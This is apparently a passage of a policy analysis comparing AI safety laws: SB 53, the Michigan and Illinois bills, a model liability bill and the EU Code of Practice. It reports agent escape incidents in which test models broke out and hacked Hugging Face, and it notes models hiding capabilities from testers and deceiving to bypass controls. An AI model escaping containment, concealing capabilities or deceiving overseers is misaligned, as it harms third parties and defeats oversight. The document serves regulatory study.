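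The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, even though it knew they were dangerous. Attorney General Rob Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

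The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute but does not mention SB 53. A prosecutor has good reasons to prefer those older laws. They allow a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, and the state is also asking the court to make the company give up profits from the challenged practices. SB 53's penalties are small by comparison, and much of the act fits the incident poorly. As far as is publicly known, the attack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would therefore count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

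A promise in the developer's own framework could have filled that gap. If the framework said "we will keep models under test off the public internet", an escape like this one would be strong evidence of a violation, even if no one was hurt. With a vaguer promise, such as to "apply containment measures appropriate to the risk", the attorney general would have to prove that the measures were inappropriate.

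### Flexibility and the charge of vagueness

The best argument for SB 53's approach is that nobody yet knows which rules to write. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Singer and colleagues do not consider the act sufficient, however. They call for stronger evaluation capacity in California and better information on serious incidents, and say the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed developers' frameworks should be.

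In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A fixed rule about biological tests would have become outdated quickly, as Anthropic's virology questions did.

Gallagher argues that the approach rewards companies for writing vague frameworks. The main example is Anthropic, which already had a detailed voluntary policy when SB 53 passed. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. By Gallagher's account, this framework is much less detailed and defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, which Gallagher considers legally unenforceable. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance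 framework would probably find that the company had complied, because the framework's requirements are so easy to meet.

That last point is a serious problem for the Illinois audit. The criticism as a whole is a little overstated, because the ban on misleading statements also covers what a company tells the public about managing catastrophic risk. If Anthropic said it was following its voluntary policy when it was not, the attorney general could still have a case. But developers still have an incentive not to promise an update within 60 days, because they can be fined for missing that deadline only if they commit to it.

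An earlier case shows why companies might be wary of precise commitments. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, anyone could have compared the two numbers, and xAI's defence would have depended entirely on finding such an exception in its own framework. xAI would not have needed that defence if it had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

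Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, has said that the lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength of SB 53, and that technologists should lead in defining good practice. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want the companies to write them either. The article suggests a system like American accounting's, where an independent expert body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision.

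A smaller change would deal with much of the problem. The legislature could replace "any criteria that trigger updates" with a requirement to state at least one such criterion, a deadline, and the parts of the framework that the developer will reconsider. Developers could no longer omit the trigger, though they could still set its threshold too high. Because they would choose the thresholds themselves, the state would not need to know the right ones.

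On 18 November 2026, Newsom, who signed SB 53, released recommendations that go considerably further. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Most of these proposals would presumably need new legislation.

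## State bills that tie thresholds to stated responses or to liability

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't require it to justify them or commit to a response. Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506, both from 2025, would require a justification and a stated response. A later Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead shield a developer from lawsuits if it publishes a safety framework. None of these three bills has become law.

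### "Intolerable" thresholds and the Seoul commitments

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would require a developer's framework to describe in detail the thresholds at which critical risks "would be considered intolerable", any justification for those thresholds, and "what the large developer will do if a threshold is surpassed". The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which a House committee adopted, uses almost the same words.

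Both bills define critical risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a summary for Michigan legislators, mistakenly gives the damage figure as $1 million. The Illinois bill originally covered any "non-trivial" risk, a lower bar than "material". Both bills include cyberattacks that a model only assists, so they would cover a large ransomware attack directed by humans, which SB 53's definition excludes.

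The wording comes from commitments AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and set out the "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model reached a threshold. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

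The bills would make only part of the voluntary Seoul commitments binding. A developer would have to follow its published framework or face a fine, but the bills leave out the pledge not to deploy. A developer could write in its framework that its safety committee will meet within a week after a threshold is crossed, and then comply by holding the meeting.

The Seoul commitments have shown that a promise to state a response can achieve little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve frameworks that companies published after the summit. It found their commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to judge whether its planned response was adequate. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers used would have scored 54%, three times the median. A law that only repeated the Seoul wording would probably produce similarly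 vague frameworks unless someone checked how clear they were.

### Tests, updates and audits in the two bills

Both bills would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to make that check. The auditor would have to report any failure to follow the framework, and any part of it too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. The developer would have to publish the report within 90 days. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework's wording "ambiguous". Under either bill, an auditor who agreed would have had to say so in the published report. Unclear wording would not in itself be a violation, but a company might find it embarrassing to leave the same passage unclear year after year.

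The testing rules resemble those of the June 2025 RAISE Act, with nearly the same list of what tests must cover. The developer would have to keep records of its tests for five years, in enough detail that the tests could be repeated.

At least every 90 days, the developer would also have to publish the conclusions of its recent risk assessments. If the risks had changed, it would have to assess the capabilities of its model that would be most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not". SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of test results only when they release a model, so these bills would reveal dangerous capabilities in models that a developer had shelved or was using only internally.

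Neither bill requires a yearly review, so any duty to amend the framework would depend entirely on what the developer wrote in it. The Michigan bill would require the framework to describe the conditions under which the developer "will modify" it, while the Illinois bill covers conditions under which the developer "may or will" do so. Of the two update clauses compared earlier, "will update within 60 days" would satisfy either bill, but "may update as appropriate" would satisfy only the Illinois one. The difference might be small in practice, because a developer covered by the Michigan bill could write that it will modify the framework whenever it considers a change appropriate.

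The bills also treat the response to a threshold and the conditions for updating safety procedures as separate topics. A developer could respond every time a model crosses a threshold by adding safeguards to the model, without ever promising to reconsider the tests or the thresholds. If it did make a material modification to its safety procedures, it would have to publish the change within 30 days but would not have to give reasons.

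The Michigan bill caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Illinois bill has the same maximum but omits the words "per violation". Under both bills, the attorney general could also seek an injunction, even against a developer that had followed its framework, if the developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk (in Michigan) or an imminent threat of catastrophic harm (in Illinois). Without that power, a developer that followed an inadequate framework would be protected from any action under the bill.

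### How the two bills stalled

The Illinois committee approved HB 3506 by 7 votes to 4 in March 2025. In April its sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, filed a second amendment that would have required public risk reports half as often and let developers keep the audit report for the attorney general to inspect instead of publishing it. The House never adopted that amendment, and three days later the bill went back to the Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025). Didech was later the House sponsor of SB 315, which Illinois enacted.

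Michigan's bill also got through one committee, the House Judiciary Committee, whose chair, Sarah Lightner, had introduced it. The Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2025) records that the committee reported the bill to the full House on 11 September 2025. The House sent it back to committee a week later. The last action listed in LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* is another referral, on 19 March 2026. The two-year session ends this month, and the bill still has a starting date of 1 January 2026.

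Business groups had opposed the bill. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), the Michigan Chamber of Commerce called the requirements burdensome and impractical, and preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute, predicted that the bill would drive AI development out of Michigan and that lawyers would bring class actions over failures to comply. The prediction about class actions looks mistaken, because only the attorney general could enforce the framework and audit rules, and the only private right to sue that the bill creates is for employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a critical risk.

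### Illinois's proposed liability shield

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it "prior to the release" of the model, and publish a report on its test results at release.

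These conditions would be easy to meet. For each threshold, the framework only has to include "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take", which a developer could hardly violate. The framework must also describe how the developer will monitor a released model for critical harm, but read literally, the bill would let the developer stop monitoring the day after release and keep its immunity. The bill does not specify when the developer should update the framework.

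A developer could also qualify without meeting the publication requirements if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar framework could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

The shield covers only critical harm, which starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the developer's incentive to be careful would fall sharply once harm reached that level. Suppose a careless release leads to an attack with a biological weapon, and a court values each serious injury at $5 million. The developer could owe $495 million if 99 people were seriously injured, but would owe nothing if 100 were, unless the victims proved that it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

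OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI argued that the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and made them liable for certain harms to children.

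Two law professors also criticised the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law does not usually require proof that a company acted intentionally or recklessly when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intention would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

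Recklessness may be easier to prove than intention. It usually means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk, so an internal finding that the model had crossed an intolerable threshold would be some of the victims' best evidence. But a developer that tested less would know less about the risks, so it would be harder to show that it was reckless.

SB 3444 never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Five days later the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Lawmakers had added a statement that SB 315 creates no new way for private citizens to sue.

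### A model bill that treats weak testing as evidence of a defect

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill that any state legislature could adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would make developers easier to sue by classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. People harmed by a defective model could then sue under the law that covers defective cars or medicines, even if the harm was not severe enough to count as critical harm.

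In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer had "implemented and maintained" reasonable protocols proportionate to the model's capabilities and foreseeable risks. It would also consider whether testing before release was reasonable "in scope, rigor, and independence", and whether the developer had tested again after materially improving the model. Relevant records include those of any decision to release a model despite risks that tests had identified.

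The word "maintained" comes close to imposing a duty to amend. If a model became much more capable and the developer kept using last year's biological test, the victims' lawyers could cite that test as evidence of a defect. Complying with regulations or following normal industry practice would not be enough for the developer to escape liability.

The model bill also deals with a developer that avoids creating evidence. Poor testing would count against the developer, and if it failed to keep the relevant records for six years, the court could assume the records would have been unfavourable. Victims would still have to prove that the defect caused their injuries, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several companies' models.

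### What would happen after an ignored test result

Suppose a developer declares its biological threshold intolerable in its framework and writes that, if a model crosses it, the company "will restrict biology questions to approved users and revise its biological tests before release". In January, tests show that a new model has crossed the threshold. The company releases the model in March without taking either step. In September, an attacker uses it to make a biological weapon that seriously injures 150 people.

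| Text | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HB 4668 (Michigan) | The finding becomes public within 120 days, and the attorney general can seek a fine or an injunction | Fine of up to $1 million per violation; victims rely on existing law |
| HB 3506 (Illinois) | Same | Fine of up to $1 million; a court hearing a negligence claim can consider the broken promise |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | The developer publishes a summary of its test results at release, but faces no penalty for ignoring its framework | The developer loses the shield because it broke its framework before release; victims rely on existing law |
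| Model liability bill | No state action | Victims can sue over a defective product, citing the ignored result and the unrevised tests |

The outcome under SB 3444 depends on the developer having made a firmer promise than the bill requires. If the framework had said only that the company "may" restrict access, it would have broken no promise, and the shield would apply unless the victims could prove intention or recklessness. Under HB 4668 and HB 3506, the attorney general could argue that "may" does not state what the developer "will do". Under the model liability bill, the wording would matter much less, because the court would judge whether the precautions were reasonable.

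If a developer's framework promises to restrict access but does not mention revising the tests, the developer can comply with HB 4668 and HB 3506 by restricting access, however outdated its tests are. Only the model liability bill specifically directs a court to consider whether the tests were adequate.

### Can liability replace a duty to amend?

Supporters of liability argue that a company facing the full cost of a disaster will improve its procedures without a specific legal duty. Suppose revising a framework would cost $20 million in work and delay, and would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the developer would have to pay for the disaster, the revision lowers its expected bill from $50 million to $25 million, which saves more than the revision costs. The Hand formula uses the same comparison, but here the company makes it in advance and in its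 own interest.

Liability has the advantage that legislators don't have to know which test result should trigger an amendment. The Future of Life Institute argues in its draft that developers are best placed to prevent harm because they alone have access to the design choices, training data and test results. Liability also covers mistakes that nobody thought to write a trigger for, such as scheduling a biological test too late in training.

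The argument fails if the developer can't pay in full. If the company in the example could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, the revision would cut its expected payout by only $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million. The company would save money by not revising the framework, even though the revision would save society $25 million in expectation. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and would probably cap their payouts.

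The other problem is that a lawsuit over a critical harm begins only after people have died or lost their property, and it may take years, during which the developer could release many more models. Until courts have decided such cases, developers have no verdicts to guide how they respond to the threat of liability. Managers who think a disaster is very unlikely, or who expect to have left the company by then, may not respond much.

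At the Illinois Senate's hearings in April 2026, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan said that lawsuits like those people were already bringing over chatbots "absolutely are not enough" as AI systems become more powerful, but that they provide an essential basis for other laws (Schweikert, 2026, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*).

That seems right for critical harm. Liability works best when harms are common enough to produce lawsuits and small enough for a company to pay for, but the harms in these bills are rare and possibly ruinous. States therefore still need a duty that the attorney general can enforce before anyone is hurt, and liability can cover some of what that duty misses. HB 3506 would have combined the two by letting the state enforce the framework and directing courts in negligence cases to consider the framework's quality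 and whether the developer had followed it. But courts would also have considered whether the social benefit of the developer's conduct outweighed the risk, which might have helped the developer of a very useful model defend a poor framework.

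## Acceptable risk and framework updates in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to obliging developers to reconsider their safety frameworks after a bad test than California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, which require this only of developers that have promised to do it. A developer that signs the Code agrees to assess its framework whenever it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and a material change in a model's capabilities can be such a reason. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

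### How Article 55 and the Code fit together

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the definition as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the European market, for example through harm to public health or security. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it is broader than the definition of catastrophic risk in the American laws.

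RGPD's *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from a model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The Code adds safety frameworks, acceptance criteria and updates, which Article 55 does not mention. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, as independent experts appointed by the European Commission.

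The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter matters only to companies with the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

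The Code does not create legal obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. If a company breaks a commitment in the Code, the Commission would therefore still have to show a breach of the Act, though the broken commitment would be useful evidence. Signing the Code also doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act. Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, a company gets a presumption of conformity only by following a European harmonised standard.

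Companies that haven't signed the Code must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. The guidelines also warn such companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a point of comparison even for Meta. If Meta has nothing like the Code's update triggers, it would have to explain how it keeps its procedures adequate. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

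### From identifying a risk to deciding whether to proceed

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text, which requires a full risk assessment before a developer releases a model. The developer first identifies the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The developer adds any others it finds and writes scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

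The developer then analyses each risk by gathering information that doesn't depend on the model (such as incident records and expert opinion), testing the model, working out the routes by which harm could occur, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. Working out those routes addresses the gap in the hypothetical trial with forty volunteers, which could not show how many other steps an attack would need. The Code accepts rough estimates of probability and severity, so a developer may describe a risk as unlikely but high-impact without giving a number.

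Next, the developer compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. For the four listed risks, the criteria must include measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, which are in effect capability thresholds. The developer may add risk estimates to them. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the framework must outline the safeguards required at each tier. The developer must also justify how its criteria keep the overall risk acceptable, since risks that are acceptable separately could be unacceptable together.

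The developer must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies as a systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. This should prevent the developer from setting its first criteria on the day of release. It is less clear whether the two-week rule also applies to later revisions.

A safety margin makes the comparison stricter. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for under-elicitation, and for safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. Suppose a tier begins at an uplift of 2.8, the limit Anthropic used in its trial of Claude Opus 4, and the developer thinks the trial may have understated uplift by a factor of 1.2. The limit then falls to 2.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.33. Opus 4's result of 2.53 would exceed it, so the developer would need the safeguards for that tier. Such a margin works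 much like a "not ruled out" trigger. However, the Code does not fix the margin's size, and a developer that chose a factor of 1.05 would not need those safeguards, because the limit would be about 2.67.

The developer may then continue with the development, release or use of the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and, "as necessary", hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must also identify, analyse and judge the risks again before proceeding.

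These duties can apply much earlier than the bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which would have stopped release and some internal use but not training. Under the Code, a developer that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training is supposed to deal with the risk before continuing.

### When a framework has been "materially undermined"

A developer could meet all these duties by changing the model without changing its framework. Measure 1.3 of the Code separately requires a "Framework assessment" every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or the developer's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, also describes this as a duty to assess the framework.

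The Code gives three examples of such grounds. The first is a material change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. The second is a serious incident or near miss that probably indicates an unacceptable risk, even if it involved another company's similar model. The third, which is closest to a bad test result, is a material change in the risks from a model, for instance because the model has developed, or is likely to develop, "materially changed capabilities". A likely change is enough, so a developer can't wait for conclusive proof.

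The assessment must consider whether the framework suits the developer's models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether the developer has followed it. The developer must then update the framework "as appropriate", including "without undue delay" after an assessment, to keep it current and at least state-of-the-art. It must record how and why it made each change.

The Code and SB 53 both use the words "as appropriate", but the Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer can't treat an update that is necessary for that purpose as optional. The Code also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what other developers already accept as best practice. A framework can therefore fall behind the state of the art as research advances, even if the developer's models haven't changed.

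In the earlier example, a developer discovered too late in training that its model had crossed a biological threshold. The Code requires a framework to describe and justify its "trigger points", the times during a model's life when the developer runs lighter tests. The late discovery would be strong evidence that those points were badly chosen. The developer would have to assess its framework straight away, and it is hard to see how a competent assessment could leave the testing schedule unchanged. This would be true whether the developer had written in its framework that it "will update within 60 days" or only that it "may update as appropriate".

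The duty is weaker when the framework has worked as planned. Suppose the developer runs the test on time, the model crosses the threshold, and the developer applies safeguards that work well. The developer could argue that the result confirms the framework's adequacy. Read literally, the Code still includes a material change in the risk as an example of reasonable grounds, so the developer would have to carry out the assessment, but it could end without any change to the tests or safeguards.

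Even a successful framework may need some amendment. It must include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and that estimate becomes outdated when a model reaches a new tier. If the model reaches the top tier, the developer must also define a new tier and outline its safeguards, because the Code requires the framework to include one that none of the developer's models has reached. For example, if a developer's cyber tiers ended at a level like OpenAI's Critical, a result like Astra's would oblige it to add another.

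Under the Code, a developer must usually assess its framework after a bad test result. It must amend the framework only if the assessment finds it inadequate or out of date, or if the result has made some of the framework's required contents obsolete. This is still closer to a duty to amend after a bad test than anything in the American laws now in force.

The main weakness is timing, because the Code sets no fixed deadline for starting or finishing an early assessment. The developer must send an updated framework to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approving it internally. A slow approval committee could therefore delay the whole process, and the AI Office would have to argue that the delay was "undue".

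### Updating a model's report

The Code's second update trigger applies to the report that a developer must give the AI Office on each model. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A developer might write that its model is safe to release because classifiers block nearly all weapons questions, and that this justification would fail if outsiders found a reliable way past the classifiers. The developer therefore writes part of its own trigger, as in California, but the Code requires it to include one.

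The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". This can happen, for example, when one of the listed conditions comes true, the model gains new tools, or a similar model is involved in a serious incident or near miss. A better testing method can also undermine the justification by casting doubt on the earlier results, even if the model itself is unchanged. The update requires a new full assessment, and the developer must again decide whether it may proceed. A bad test result can therefore lead the developer to withdraw a released model.

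If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. Google has signed the Code, so a dispute like the one over its Deep Think update could also arise under the Code. Google could again argue that the change in capability was not material, but the AI Office could check that argument against an unredacted report.

| Duty | Time limit |
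|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
| Assess the framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner on reasonable grounds |
| Update the framework after an assessment | "Without undue delay" |
| Send the AI Office the framework or an update | Five business days after internal approval |
| Send the AI Office a new model's report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report |
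| Update a model's report | Within a reasonable time; before release for deliberate changes; at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Send the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after internal approval |
| Report a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

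### What testing the Code requires

In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Unlike SB 53, the Code sets standards for those tests. It suggests methods such as question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and trials of human uplift. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour.

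The Code requires tests to be reproducible and their results to be valid both within the test and as a guide to real use. Its examples of good practice include large enough samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions. Anthropic's small uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 could be challenged on sample size and statistical power. But since the Code sets no minimum sample size, Anthropic could reply that few larger trials existed at the time.

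When eliciting a model's capabilities, testers must use techniques that reduce the chance of missing one, including one the model deliberately hides. They must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios, which may mean fine-tuning the model or giving it more tools and computing power. They must also match how products are likely to use the model.

Developers must test their safeguards against jailbreaks, fine-tuning and similar attacks, and the testing must be more thorough the more the release decision relies on those safeguards. Their report to the AI Office must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must also include all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The samples would help an official notice, for instance, that software errors caused a low score.

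Testing teams need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, as well as enough staff, computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. These standards apply to the full assessment before release but not to the lighter tests during training, so a developer could miss an early warning without breaking the testing rules.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they may not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A developer can also skip outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then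 allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the developer must keep looking for evidence that its judgement was wrong. It might collect user reports, pay people who find flaws, or watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These rules strengthen the update triggers, because an outsider's published finding can provide the "reasonable grounds" that the developer's own tests did not.

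### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

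The European Commission sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. The requests did not imply that any recipient had broken the law.

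Anthropic and OpenAI soon faced more specific questions, because during the summer their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission requested information from both in October and sent further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had occurred in Europe.

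ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon why the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This reveals a gap in the Code, because its reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

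The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026). This question is relevant to the update triggers because serious incidents and near misses can oblige a developer to revisit both its framework and its model reports. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

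On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 5 December, the Commission had neither announced a formal investigation nor fined either company.

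### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The companies may have a defence in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that a separate provision also excludes such models from the Act's scope. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model that is still in testing.

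Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This would let the Commission act on the summer's incidents, but it fits the text poorly. The exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market, and it isn't obvious that a developer does so when an agent escapes.

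Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it expressly includes systemic risks from the "development" of models. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption removed everything that happens before release. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because the word would still cover further development of a model already on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

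Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models took part. It covers work before a model is placed on the market, so it shouldn't protect a test of a model that the company already sells. Heavy internal use may also bring an unreleased model under the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

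If a court accepted a broad exemption, the Code's rules on development would be weaker, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act's obligations. A developer might then have no enforceable duty to stop training or revise its framework after a bad early test result. That result would still matter at release, when the developer has to justify the model's risks to the AI Office.

### Who decides what is acceptable

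One objection to the Code is that developers still choose their own acceptance criteria. They set the tiers, the safety margin and the safeguards, and judge whether their own model passes. A company under pressure to release could set its tiers too high, or describe a serious risk as "moderate". The Code requires the criteria to be measurable and justified, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

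The Code's defenders can reply that the AI Office does not have to accept the developer's answer. The developer must give it the unredacted framework and, unless national security law prevents this, unredacted model reports. *Article 91* lets the Commission demand any further information it needs to assess compliance, and the Commission can also evaluate the model. An Illinois auditor might have to pass a framework with an absurdly high threshold, but the AI Office could reject the developer's claim that such a threshold keeps the risk acceptable.

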